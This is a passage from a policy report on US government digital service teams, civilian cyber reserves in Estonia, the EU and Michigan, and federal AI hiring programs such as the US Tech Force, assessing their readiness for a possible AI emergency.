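In August 2014 the Obama administration created the US Digital Service inside the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and Dickerson became its head. The service sent small teams to work inside agencies' existing programs, on assignments ranging from a two-week diagnosis to several months of work, according to its *High Priority Projects*. By November 2015 it had about 100 employees.

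The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, had started a similar team called 18F five months earlier. 18F mostly built software and advised agencies on buying it. GSA also housed the Presidential Innovation Fellows and, from 2021, the US Digital Corps, which recruited people early in their careers.

| | Usual term | Source of money | Placement |
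|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | Two years | Funds from Congress | Small teams inside an agency's program |
| 18F | Two years, renewable for two more | Fees from client agencies | Project teams based at GSA |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | One year | Mainly host agencies | Experienced individuals sent to agencies |
| US Digital Corps | Two years | Mainly host agencies | Early-career fellows sent to one agency for the full term |

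Members of all four programs were full-time federal employees, which solved the employment problem of 2013 and made each program closer to a standing corps than to a reserve. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog warns on 18F's finances* (2016), 18F had hired 173 people by March 2016, 162 of them under Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the usual hiring competition. US Digital Corps fellows were also GSA employees, and GSA matched each of them with an agency after asking both sides for their preferences. The 2024 class had 70 fellows, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

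How each team was funded probably affected whether it could respond to an emergency. 18F had to recover its costs by billing agencies, so it lost money on any engineer it kept free for a crisis. The US Digital Service could use its funds from Congress to send people without first negotiating a fee.

In 2015, the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database, which holds visa and passport records, broke down for several weeks. A Digital Service team helped stabilize it, according to Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016). The service was created for this kind of emergency, but its share of the credit is unclear because it did not carry out the repair alone.

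### Satisfied clients and weak measures

GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) surveyed the agency managers responsible for 32 projects with 18F and 13 with the US Digital Service. For the 18F projects, 23 managers were satisfied, three were moderately dissatisfied and five did not answer. For the Digital Service projects, nine were satisfied and four did not answer.

These are good results, and 18F welcomed them in *GAO review shows satisfied customers and areas for improvement* (2016). But managers' satisfaction with the visiting engineers is weak evidence that a system works better, especially that it still does a year after they leave.

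GAO also found that neither team measured its results properly. The Digital Service had performance measures for only one of its goals. GSA accepted the criticism and gave 18F six goals based on results. The Digital Service replied that its published goals were never meant to test whether it achieved its mission, and that it instead reported on each project's problem, solution and impact. In 2022 and 2024, the budget office told GAO that it would take no further action.

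The Digital Service's reply is partly reasonable, since a visa database and a benefits website have few measurable results in common. But a team that writes up its own projects has an incentive to emphasize the successful ones. The Digital Service could at least have published how quickly it arrived after each request and whether the repaired system still worked a year later.

Relations with agencies' own technology offices were a more practical problem. Federal law makes each agency's chief information officer responsible for its computer systems, and a team with White House backing could easily bypass that officer. Of four agencies that GAO examined in 2016, only one had defined how its digital team and its chief information officer should work together. The first night at HealthCare.gov shows why a rescue team wants to skip normal procedures, but the chief information officer has to keep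 the system running after the team leaves.

By February 2021, all three agencies with their own digital teams had settled the question. Having only three was disappointing, because the 2016 budget had proposed money for teams at 25 agencies. Nine of those 25 told GAO in 2016 that they did not plan to start one that year, mostly because they had not received the money.

In June 2016, members of a House committee asked whether the government could rely on engineers who came only for short rotations and whether its digital teams competed with private firms, according to Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016). Partnership for Public Service's *Mobilizing Tech Talent* (2018), written with the first two heads of recruiting at the Digital Service, partly answered the fair question about rotations by urging agencies to hire senior technologists and train the technical staff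 they already had.

18F also lost $31.66 million between its launch and mid-2016, which GSA's inspector general blamed on inaccurate projections, rapid hiring and too much time that 18F could not bill to clients, Federal News Network reported. John Paul Farmer, a co-founder of the Presidential Innovation Fellows, had responded to an earlier warning about 18F's finances in June 2016 by arguing that startups need capital to grow and that the team would close its funding gap over time, according to Nextgov. He added that the Pentagon had reported saving $150 million thanks to 18F.

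### Conversion and closure, 2025–2026

On January 20, 2025, President Trump issued an order that renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and created a temporary organization inside it, to last until July 4, 2026. The stated mission was to make the government more efficient by modernizing federal technology and software, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). This was close to the Digital Service's original purpose, but the new group became known mainly for cutting costs. The existing staff formed a separate team, which still advertised two-year posts after the change, according to Briefly's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government*.

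In February 2025, 21 of the longer-serving staff resigned together. They wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems, endanger people's data or dismantle public services. Elon Musk, who was leading the DOGE effort, called them Democratic holdovers who had refused to return to the office.

GSA closed 18F on March 1 and told its employees that the administration had judged their work non-critical. By then 18F had carried out both of GAO's recommendations, including setting a goal to recover its full costs.

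The president and GSA could act this quickly because neither team had its own statute. The White House connection had helped the Digital Service get into agencies that might have ignored an ordinary consultant, but it also let the next president convert the service with one order. By contrast, a law protects FEMA's capabilities, and it gave opponents of the cuts there grounds to sue, although it did not prevent heavy staff losses.

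How much ability remains is hard to establish. GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) identified 206 people who held DOGE positions in the Executive Office of the President at any time between January 20, 2025 and January 31, 2026. MeriTalk reported that 27 were special government employees, temporary appointees who may keep substantial outside financial interests. The total of 206 does not show how many people remained at the end of that period or how many could repair a failing system.

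The temporary organization ended on schedule in July 2026. The order did not close the wider DOGE Service, and GAO notes that its staff could continue working. Moynihan (2026), in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech*, writes that the permanent part seems inactive and that the administration also eliminated technology units at the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. WTOP News reports in *DOGE won't get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (2026) that the president's proposed budget has no money for DOGE and that the White House will not publish a closing report.

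Some former DOGE staff now work at other agencies, and the administration is recruiting early-career technologists through the US Tech Force, a program centered on AI. Neither group is an obvious replacement for a team with ten years' experience of going into troubled agencies. If another important website failed this winter, the White House might well have to recruit people to fix it by phone again.

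## Civilian cyber reserves in Europe and the United States

Cyber reserves are the closest technical precedent for a reserve of AI experts because an AI emergency could easily combine the same difficulties as a cyberattack. A government under cyberattack may have only hours to give outsiders access to secret or commercially sensitive systems, and the attacker may still be inside. Most of the specialists it needs work for private companies. By contrast, the engineers who repaired HealthCare.gov faced no attacker, and everyone already knew that the site had failed.

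Governments have tried several quite different designs.

| | Who serves | Terms | Who can ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit | Citizen volunteers | Unpaid, free to decline | Government authorities |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Private security firms | Paid contracts, agreed in advance | EU member states and institutions, some other countries |
| Michigan's volunteer corps | State residents with cyber skills | Unpaid, free to decline | Organizations under attack, through a state department |
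| US Army's Detachment 201 | Technology executives | Part-time Army Reserve officers | The Army |

### Estonia's volunteers

In spring 2007, during street protests in Estonia, attackers flooded the country's websites with so much traffic that online banking stopped working for a time. The attacks surprised state agencies, but specialists at banks and other companies had seen similar ones and could help quickly because many already knew one another. That September Ülo Jaaksoo, who ran the software company Cybernetica, proposed organizing such specialists along the lines of the Estonian Defence League, an armed volunteer organization founded in 1918. The League's first cyber groups started work in Tallinn and Tartu in 2009, and the government formally established the Cyber Defence Unit in January 2011.

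*The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League* (Kaska, Osula and Stinissen, 2013) examines the unit's rules at the request of the Estonian defense ministry. An applicant has to be an adult Estonian citizen with relevant knowledge, which can be technical, legal or educational. Two members normally recommend the applicant and are morally responsible for the choice. The applicant also goes through a background check, and the unit's commander decides within three months. In 2013 the League's health requirements also applied to the unit, and Kaska and colleagues thought some of them might needlessly exclude people who would only work at a computer.

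Members receive no salary, but they can take up to ten days of unpaid leave for League activities and ask the League to make up part of their lost pay. The League does not publish the unit's size, so outsiders cannot estimate how many people the unit could send.

The Estonian Defence League Act (2013) lets the government call on the League to help with cyber security under the direction of a competent authority. The detailed procedure was still in draft when Kaska and colleagues described it.

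1. A private company that needs help approaches the Information System Authority (RIA), the agency responsible for the security of state systems, or another authorized body. That body first considers whether it can deal with the problem itself.
2. RIA, or an authority responsible for internal security, sends the League's commander a request that sets out the purpose, the tasks and the likely duration.
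3. The commander weighs the urgency, the danger to people and property, the cost, and whether members with the right skills are free.
4. The members who agree to serve work under a superior from the League, who takes direction from the authority that asked for help.

The draft made the unit a last resort, to be called up only if the responsible authority could not do the job in time and had no other means of getting it done. Even then, its members were not guaranteed to come. A member with a compelling reason may refuse a duty without penalty before starting it, and has to follow lawful orders only once the duty has started. In a major attack, the most useful members will probably be busy defending their own employers.

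Kaska and colleagues considered agreements in which employers would promise to release key people. They expected employers to insist on a clause excusing them from this promise in an unforeseeable crisis, which is when the government would most want the help. They suggested stronger legal guarantees for members and employers during a crisis. They also argued that planners should expect absences and value the unit largely for its training and the trust it builds among specialists.

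Confidentiality was another obstacle. In 2013 neither the League's law nor the draft procedure obliged members to protect a company's confidential information. Disclosing business secrets was a crime only if someone did it for commercial purposes or to cause damage. A company could ask for a non-disclosure agreement, but might not have time to negotiate one during an attack. Members also need a security clearance to work on classified government systems. Because getting one can take three months or more, the study recommended clearing a core group of volunteers beforehand.

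Liability was also partly unsettled. Members are financially responsible for equipment the League lends them, and the League must provide for those injured on duty. But Kaska and colleagues left open what a third party could claim if volunteers damaged its systems. A hospital or power company would probably want an answer before opening its network to the volunteers.

### What the Estonian unit has done

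The unit spends most of its time on training. It has helped organize Locked Shields, an international cyber defense exercise, since 2010. In 2012 it ran an exercise for government ministries called Cyber Fever, which simulated a power cut in Tartu, failing internet connections and compromised national databases. A lieutenant in the unit said that several ministries changed their procedures as a result, and that the government refused to let the big banks move their servers out of the country. These would be unusually concrete results for an exercise, but the claim comes from the unit that ran it.

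The unit has played a smaller part in real emergencies. For a master's thesis, *The Role of Co-production in National Cyber Security and Cyber Resilience*, Turu (2021) interviewed nine experts about the unit. In 2017 Estonia discovered a security flaw in its national identity cards, which people use to sign documents, access their health records and vote online. Volunteers from the unit watched the media and internet for false rumors that might cause panic, and for signs that anyone was organizing an attack on the cards. Some of the experts thought this contribution was minor or had not heard of it, while the unit's chief considered it important.

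One interviewee said there were volunteers in every working group and that the crisis would not have gone so well without them. Another said the authorities turned down most offers of help because the problem was so technical and somebody would have had to organize the helpers. Both accounts could be true, because the working groups needed a few people with rare skills and had little use for many general volunteers.

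In April 2020 Estonia's Health Board asked the unit for analysts and IT specialists. The board's COVID-19 data was stored in several incompatible systems, and the volunteers, assisted by conscripts from the military's cyber command, helped combine it so that the board could track the epidemic faster. Many IT specialists were freer to help during the pandemic than they would have been during a large cyberattack.

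Turu also found that RIA had never clearly said which skills it would need from volunteers in a crisis. One expert wanted the authorities to name the skills, train people where there were gaps, and then test them in an exercise. HHS made a similar mistake with its disaster medical teams when it set a membership target without working out which skills it lacked.

Estonia has since built a broader reserve. RIA's *Cyber Security in Estonia 2025* (2025) describes it as a group of experts from RIA, other state IT agencies and the Cyber Defence Unit. RIA can call on these experts when an attack severely disrupts a critical service and the affected organization cannot cope. Including government staff should make the reserve more dependable, because the state can reassign its own employees but has to ask volunteers.

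This reserve has more than a hundred experts and holds a large exercise every year, according to RIA's *‘In the worst case, we could be without electricity for days’*. In 2025 nearly 200 people from about ten organizations practiced with Elering, the national electricity grid operator. They had to respond to an intruder who might be able to control the grid remotely, and weigh the security of its systems against the risk of a blackout. Ministries also took part, so the exercise tested decision-makers as well as technical staff.

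### The EU's standby contracts

The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. The reserve is made up of private firms that the EU contracts and pays in advance to help during a serious cyber incident. Each firm decides which of its employees to send.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the EU Cybersecurity Reserve under an August 2025 agreement, according to ENISA's *How will the EU Cybersecurity Reserve be funded?*. A member state asks for help through its cyber crisis authority or national incident response team, and ENISA assesses the request. EU institutions apply through their own response team, CERT-EU. The European Commission says the help can go to organizations in critical sectors such as health and energy.

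ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that every selected firm has passed an assessment of whether EU member states or their nationals, or those of certain other eligible countries, control it directly or indirectly. This check addresses the risk that a hostile government could reach a victim's network through a contractor. It reveals little about the skill of individual engineers, which ENISA has to judge in other ways when it buys the services.

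The budget is €36 million over three years, or €12 million a year. Divided equally among the 27 member states, that is about €444,000 each per year. If a specialist costs €2,000 a day, an invented but plausible price, the annual budget would buy 6,000 days of work, enough to send a team of 20 people for 30 days ten times. This seems adequate for a handful of separate attacks, but it would cover little of the work needed if one attack hit hospitals in a dozen countries in the same week.

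ENISA can convert unused incident-response services into preparedness work if the contract allows it. A firm might then test a hospital's defenses instead of waiting for an attack. This is a sensible answer to the common complaint that a reserve wastes money in quiet years, and it also familiarizes firms with systems they may later have to restore. But if ENISA converts too many hours early in a contract, it will have fewer left for an attack near the end.

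Little information about the reserve's use is public. Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* reports that Moldova is the only non-EU country to have benefited so far. The Commission has proposed adding Ukraine. A non-EU country is eligible only if its agreement to take part in the Digital Europe Programme, the EU fund that pays for the reserve, specifically provides for such help. ENISA told Agence Europe that it could not give details of the services or their users.

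There are good reasons for this secrecy, since naming a victim can embarrass it and help other attackers. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the firms arrive on time or do the work well. ENISA could, without naming anyone, publish the number of requests, the typical response time and the share of hours it converted.

### Michigan's corps

In 2013, under Governor Rick Snyder, Michigan became the first US state to set up a volunteer cyber corps, according to the National Governors Association (2022). The association also counts Wisconsin and Ohio among the leaders. The Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps began as a partnership between two state departments and Merit Network, an internet services organization. Merit found the first 50 experts by word of mouth, according to Route Fifty's *How volunteers help states shore up cybersecurity* (2022).

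Candidates were interviewed, took an online test and had their résumés reviewed. They promised to keep what they learned confidential, and members maintained their skills through exercises and annual certifications. As of March 2015, the corps received no state funding and had never been activated, according to StateTech (2015).

The corps had still not been used when state lawmakers later looked for ways to widen its role. SoS-VO's *Fighting cyberattacks with volunteers* explains that the corps was meant for a major attack on the state, while the attacks that occurred were much smaller. A city or school with infected computers could have used the help but did not qualify for it.

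Michigan's *Cyber Civilian Corps Act* (Act 132 of 2017) set out a procedure for more ordinary incidents. An organization affected by an attack may ask the state's technology department for volunteers, and the department decides whether to send them. Deployment is voluntary, as in Estonia, and volunteers must accept each deployment in writing. They must also submit fingerprints for criminal record checks by the state police and the FBI.

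By then, the state had taken over the corps from its private managers and hired a part-time manager. According to the National Governors Association (2020), the state originally placed volunteers in ten regional teams so that it could send a team anywhere in Michigan. It later considered organizing teams by industry instead, since volunteers can do much of the work remotely. Organizing by industry seems better suited to the problem, because a distant expert in hospital systems is more useful to a hospital than a nearby bank specialist.

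A state audit then found that 35 of the corps' 99 volunteers had not had a background check, according to Corp Magazine. Two later failed the check and lost their status. At the time of the audit, therefore, at most 64 volunteers, or 65 percent, were fully vetted, and some of those may not have been free or willing to serve. Unchecked volunteers had been able to join calls and training sessions, where they might have learned about the state's defenses.

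Officials also admitted that they had not adequately evaluated whether the training worked, although volunteers often discussed it. The department agreed to vet people more thoroughly, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Michigan's volunteer cyber corps expands despite critical audit report*. It planned to expand the corps to 120 members within two months, and the think tank New America called for a national version with 25,000. The audit is a reason for caution about a national corps, because a program that had trouble vetting 99 people would need a very different administration to vet 250 times as many.

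The corps still exists under the name MiCyberCorps and is recruiting, according to the State of Michigan's *MiCyberCorps* page.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army used its existing reserve to bring in four technology executives, making them lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps. MeriTalk lists them as Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI the previous November.

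The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes the unit's members as part-time senior advisers who would work on targeted projects. Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually do* (2025) reported that the details were vague at the launch, though the executives would have to attend an officers' course and take a fitness test. The Army did not set up Detachment 201 for emergencies, but the unit is relevant to an emergency reserve because it shows that a government can quickly give well-known technologists a formal appointment and a place in a chain of command, even if they keep their jobs.

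The main objection to commissioning them also concerns their jobs. The four officers would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Defense Department, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com article. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the service would try to prevent any conflict between the executives' Army work and the companies that still employed them.

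That answer is weak, because an adviser can help an employer without working on any contract. If an officer persuades a general that the Army needs a certain kind of AI software, every company that sells it benefits, possibly including the officer's employer. The advice might be sincere and even correct, but the general can't easily tell whether it is.

The Army has a reasonable argument for taking some of this risk, since banning anyone with a commercial interest would exclude many of the best candidates. It could reduce the risk by recruiting more people who have recently left such companies, though they may still own shares. It could also publish which projects each officer works on.

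The program has continued despite the criticism. On June 10, 2026, the Army swore in three more executives, as DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports. They were Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare; Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, a former Reddit executive who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) quotes Piantino saying people with relevant experience "have a duty to offer their service."

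The new cohort brought the unit to seven members. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that their companies hold billions of dollars in defense contracts and that concern about conflicts of interest is growing.

An emergency reserve could manage such conflicts of interest more easily than an advisory unit. It can send a Meta engineer to an incident involving another company's model, although the engineer would then see a competitor's secrets. Advice on long-term strategy affects the whole market, so there are fewer topics in which an adviser has no stake.

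### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. federal government has no equivalent of the Estonian unit, though Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, have tried for years to start one. Their *Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2022) proposed a pilot project, and a Senate committee approved the bill that April.

In 2023 the senators split the idea into two bills. One would have created a reserve in the Department of Homeland Security, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs endorsed it. The other, the *Department of Defense Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve Act* (2023), would have had the Army run a pilot. It went to the Armed Services Committee in March and did not advance. In July the senators also tried to add a pilot to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2023).

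Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, and none of these efforts appears to have produced a working reserve. The idea had support from both parties, so it probably stalled more from low priority than from strong opposition.

Congress has recently paid more attention to a full-time military force. In June 2026 the Senate narrowly rejected Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a Cyber Force under the Army, according to *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (Novelly, 2026). Such a force would be a standing corps, but it would not give civilian agencies a way to call on specialists who prefer to stay in private industry.

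### Volunteers or paid firms

Volunteers are the better choice for building skills and personal trust across many organizations, and they can include people a government could never afford to hire. But officials Turu interviewed understood that keeping volunteers' skills up to date takes considerable resources, and they worried that routine work would wear people out. Volunteers are also a poor choice for tasks that must be finished by a fixed time, since both Estonia and Michigan let them decline.

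A paid firm can accept a deadline and a penalty for missing it, replace tired engineers, and sign a contract covering secrecy and damage before an attack begins. These are large advantages in the first days of an emergency. However, a firm may sell standby service to more customers than it can help at once, just as a hospital and a federal medical team may both be counting on the same nurse. ENISA could guard against this by asking firms how many people they have promised to other clients. Spending public money on contracts also does less to build expertise inside the government.

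For AI, there may be too few specialized firms for a government to rely on contracts alone. It would probably need to contract with the few suitable firms for urgent work and appoint individuals for rarer skills. It would also need some staff of its own to direct both groups.

A reserve may go years without a call-up simply because the country has been lucky, so inactivity alone is not evidence that it has failed. But an inactive reserve can decay without anyone noticing. Michigan's corps had gone years without a deployment before auditors found that a third of its members lacked a background check. Estonia gave its volunteers smaller jobs between crises, such as helping to test the national online voting system. Similar work would probably have exposed Michigan's problem much earlier, because somebody would have had to ask who the volunteers were before giving them access.

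## Federal programs to recruit AI specialists

The US government still has no civilian cyber reserve, but since 2023 two administrations have tried to hire AI specialists as full-time federal employees. The largest program, the US Tech Force, had about 500 engineers at work in November 2026, half the goal for its first group. Most of them build software or help agencies use AI. Little in their job descriptions or entrance tests suggests that they could work out why an advanced AI model was failing.

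### The AI talent surge and the Homeland Security AI Corps

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a rapid increase in the government's AI staff, known as the AI talent surge. To speed up hiring, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, let agencies use direct-hire authority for certain AI-related jobs and make temporary Schedule A appointments of people who would help carry out the order (Government Executive, *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI*, 2024).

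The surge brought in around 250 people in its first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That would be about ten each if they were divided evenly among two dozen large departments and agencies. It is also hard to tell from the total what skills the recruits had, because the order gave agencies many tasks besides testing AI models.

It is unclear how many of the 250 were still in government at the end of 2025. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and 386,826 people left the federal workforce over the following year, according to Fortune (2026). Most resigned or retired, but thousands were probationary employees, who had been in their jobs for less than a year. Many of the surge's recruits would have been on probation in early 2025.

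The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started recruiting its own AI Corps in February 2024, had its first 10 members by June and planned to have 50 by the end of the year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS hires initial cohort of 10 to join its AI Corps* (2024). DHS modeled the corps on the US Digital Service, with a central group of experts who would help different offices adopt AI. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) lists fentanyl trafficking, online child sexual exploitation and cybersecurity among the areas the corps planned to work on.

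The DHS AI Corps may never have reached 50 members. In a March 2026 update to *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires*, Werner (2024) gives its size as more than 30 technologists, who supported AI trials in cybersecurity, immigration services and infrastructure protection. Werner adds that the corps' status had changed significantly since August 2025. This account is secondhand, so the figure is only a rough guide.

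An agency may also keep specialists on the payroll but assign them to other work, which a headcount would not reveal. In October 2025, DHS moved hundreds of national security specialists, including cyber staff, into jobs supporting deportations and said it would dismiss anyone who refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Moves Hundreds of Security Staffers to Immigration Crackdown* (2025). Some of those reassigned had been issuing alerts about threats to government agencies and critical infrastructure.

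### How the Tech Force works

OPM launched the US Tech Force on December 15, 2025, with a goal of about 1,000 recruits a year. Most are near the start of their careers and serve for two years. Agencies can extend that to four, but recruits have no right to a permanent job afterwards.

Tech Force technologists earn between $150,000 and $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). The US Digital Corps, the previous program for early-career technologists, started its fellows in Washington at $86,000. OPM can offer more because it placed the Tech Force jobs at GS-14, one of the highest grades on the standard federal pay scale, while the Digital Corps hired at GS-9.

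The first job posting on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, closed on February 2, 2026. It set out the following steps.

1. Applicants take a 90-minute online coding test with a pass mark. If OPM is short of staff, it may advance only the highest scorers.
2. Personnel specialists review a résumé of at most two pages. It has to show a year's experience of coordinating software work, running projects, solving technical problems and explaining them to others. Internships and student organizations count.
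3. Applicants who pass have one or more technical interviews.
4. OPM puts the successful ones on a list that it shares with agencies across the government.
5. An agency interviews the people it likes, makes an offer and then starts a background investigation.

OPM finds and tests the recruits, but the agencies hire and pay for them. Tech Force teams report to the head of their agency or someone the head designates. Some recruits join existing units instead.

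Technology companies in the program offer training, nominate some of their own employees for temporary service, and help recruits find private jobs afterwards. OPM named 29 partners at the launch, including Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, and later added nine more. Neither list includes Anthropic.

They also lend experienced managers, who take unpaid leave and become full-time federal employees. The managers must follow government ethics rules but do not have to sell their shares, according to Fortune (2025). A March 2026 Justice Department memo also lets them keep stock their employer has granted but they do not yet fully own. Ethics experts are uneasy about this, and it carries much the same risk as the Army's Detachment 201. In late May 2026, the first manager was about to start work at OPM and about 15 more were in the pipeline, according to FedScoop's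 *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

### Half the target

OPM director Scott Kupor said at the launch that he wanted the first cohort on board by the end of March, FedScoop reported. OPM released its first two lists of candidates only that month, according to Federal News Network (2026). The latest count is 500 Tech Force engineers, which Kupor gave in a talk on November 17 (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

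| 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| March | First two lists of candidates released |
| Mid-April | More than 700 candidates on three lists |
| Late May | About 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
| June | About 60 at work |
| Mid-November | About 500 at work |

Kupor said the Tech Force was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal. Since June it has added roughly 80 people a month. At that pace, it would reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year after Kupor's original date. Even so, it has put twice as many people to work in eleven months as the AI talent surge hired in a year.

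A lack of candidates did not cause the delay. On June 2, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) informed agencies that 911 people had passed the Tech Force tests and were available: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. Another 549 entry-level cyber specialists were available through CyberCorps, a government scholarship program. Kupor asked agencies to check these lists before advertising similar jobs and to address anything delaying their selections, such as funding, security checks or a shortage of interviewers.

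LawAI had predicted much of this in early 2026. It noted that Schedule A appointments can in theory be much quicker than ordinary federal hiring, which takes about 100 days. But a security clearance typically takes two to six months or more, agencies had no dedicated money for the recruits, and several agencies might pursue the same person.

LawAI also pointed to a discouraging precedent in the Presidential Management Fellows program, where OPM likewise picked finalists and left the hiring to agencies. Over the ten years before the program ended in 2025, half the finalists on average never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and their slow procedures gave candidates time to find other work.

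The institute mainly proposed interim clearances, which let people start work while the full investigation continues, and congressional funding for salaries and projects. It also suggested a central matching system like the Epidemic Intelligence Service's.

Later events mostly support this diagnosis. In late May, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had only just begun background checks on the people it had chosen. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained in June that onboarding people took too long even after the Tech Force had supplied them.

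Hiring rules and habits created other obstacles. Personnel offices were unsure whether they had to consider laid-off federal workers first, though this type of appointment does not require it. Veterans' preference does apply, so qualified veterans rank ahead of everyone else on a list. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security program for cloud services, wrote in August that the preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and was temporarily placed on leave over the post.

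Agencies may also distrust one another's tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* reports that some agencies in earlier shared hiring efforts screened candidates a second or third time, which created more work than recruiting separately would have. The federation proposes having people with the relevant expertise help design the tests from the start.

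The AI Talent Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on December 10, 2025, would help federal hiring teams judge candidates for AI jobs. It does not appear to have become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before January 2027, it will lapse, which would also be a loss for any emergency reserve.

### OPM's case for the program

Kupor mainly argues that the government has too few young technologists. Only 7 percent of federal employees are under 30. The high salaries help agencies compete with private companies, and the partnerships are meant to assure recruits that employers will value their government experience. In Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), Kupor also says that, unlike earlier digital teams, the program hires its members directly into agencies.

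Some early evidence supports OPM. Eric Sidle, the housing department's chief information officer, called the candidates impressive, praised the screening and said he would take 50 to 100 of them if he could. But one person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the candidates lacked the experience and skills usual for GS-14 employees, and that it was unclear how their pay would affect colleagues' morale. The first recruit to start at OPM had graduated from college the year before.

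The two-year term is harder to defend if the aim is to rebuild the workforce. LawAI proposed letting people who complete their terms move into permanent federal jobs without competing against the public. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill, introduced in November 2026, that would also give them a faster route. Without a change like these, most of the first cohort could be gone by the end of 2028, just as they have learned how their agencies' systems work.

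OPM is also trying to recruit young people through ordinary hiring. In August 2026 it set a goal for early-career people to make up at least 33 percent of the government's external hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

### Cuts to agency technology staff

The Tech Force has replaced only a small fraction of the technologists who left. In May 2026 Nextgov/FCW reported that the previous year's cuts had removed almost 20,000 technology employees, while FedScoop found in OPM's data that the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump took office. The two counts probably define technology jobs differently. By November, the program had supplied about one engineer for every 33 to 40 departures, depending on the count.

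This comparison is somewhat unfair to OPM, since a recruit who knows current AI tools may be more useful to some projects than a departing specialist in an old system. In an emergency, though, an agency may most need the specialist it lost, as the HealthCare.gov rescue suggests.

The cuts may also make AI failures harder to notice. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an Agriculture Department IT official said staff losses had made it "untenable" to keep a person checking the work of AI systems. One official's remark doesn't show how common this is, but if other agencies are in the same position, a faulty system could make many wrong decisions before anyone calls for help.

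### War Force

In June 2026 OPM started a branch of the Tech Force for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* calls for engineers who have deployed advanced technologies, including frontier AI. They must be eligible for a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and some will work inside individual military units. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes the recruits as young people on two-year terms.

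The requirements are looser than the announcement suggests. A Tech Force posting for the department's "forward deployed engineers", open until July 17, accepted experience with "data pipelines, AI/ML models, automation tools, or other systems", so an applicant could qualify without having worked on an AI model. The USAJOBS notice also required a general aptitude assessment and a coding test, and the technical skills it listed were programming, understanding requirements and debugging.

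Other military jobs in the Tech Force have little to do with AI. *Mission Engineer*, a USAJOBS posting open until December 22, 2026, is for experts in subjects such as hypersonic flight, radar or undersea warfare who would simulate weapons. The job pays $143,913 to $187,093 and requires a clearance for some of the most sensitive classified information.

The department planned to start choosing engineers in August from the summer round, but it is unclear how many it has hired. According to Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, OPM had already started a similar NASA Force in March, and Kupor plans more recruitment for particular departments. Department-specific recruitment could help an agency get people with the right background if it asks for the right skills.

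### Staff who spread AI and staff who can handle an AI emergency

These programs mostly recruit people who build software or bring AI tools into an agency's work. The Tech Force lists AI implementation, application development, data modernization and digital service delivery among its projects. When officials presented early results at a White House meeting, they talked about modernizing old systems and improving digital services, according to OPM. An emergency may require different specialists, who can find out what a frontier model is doing wrong or how someone is misusing it.

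Suppose an agency's benefits chatbot, built on a frontier model, starts showing users other people's records. A good software engineer can switch it off, check whether the agency's own code gave it access to the wrong database, and restore an earlier version. Many failures of government AI tools will probably be like this, and Tech Force recruits should be useful in fixing them.

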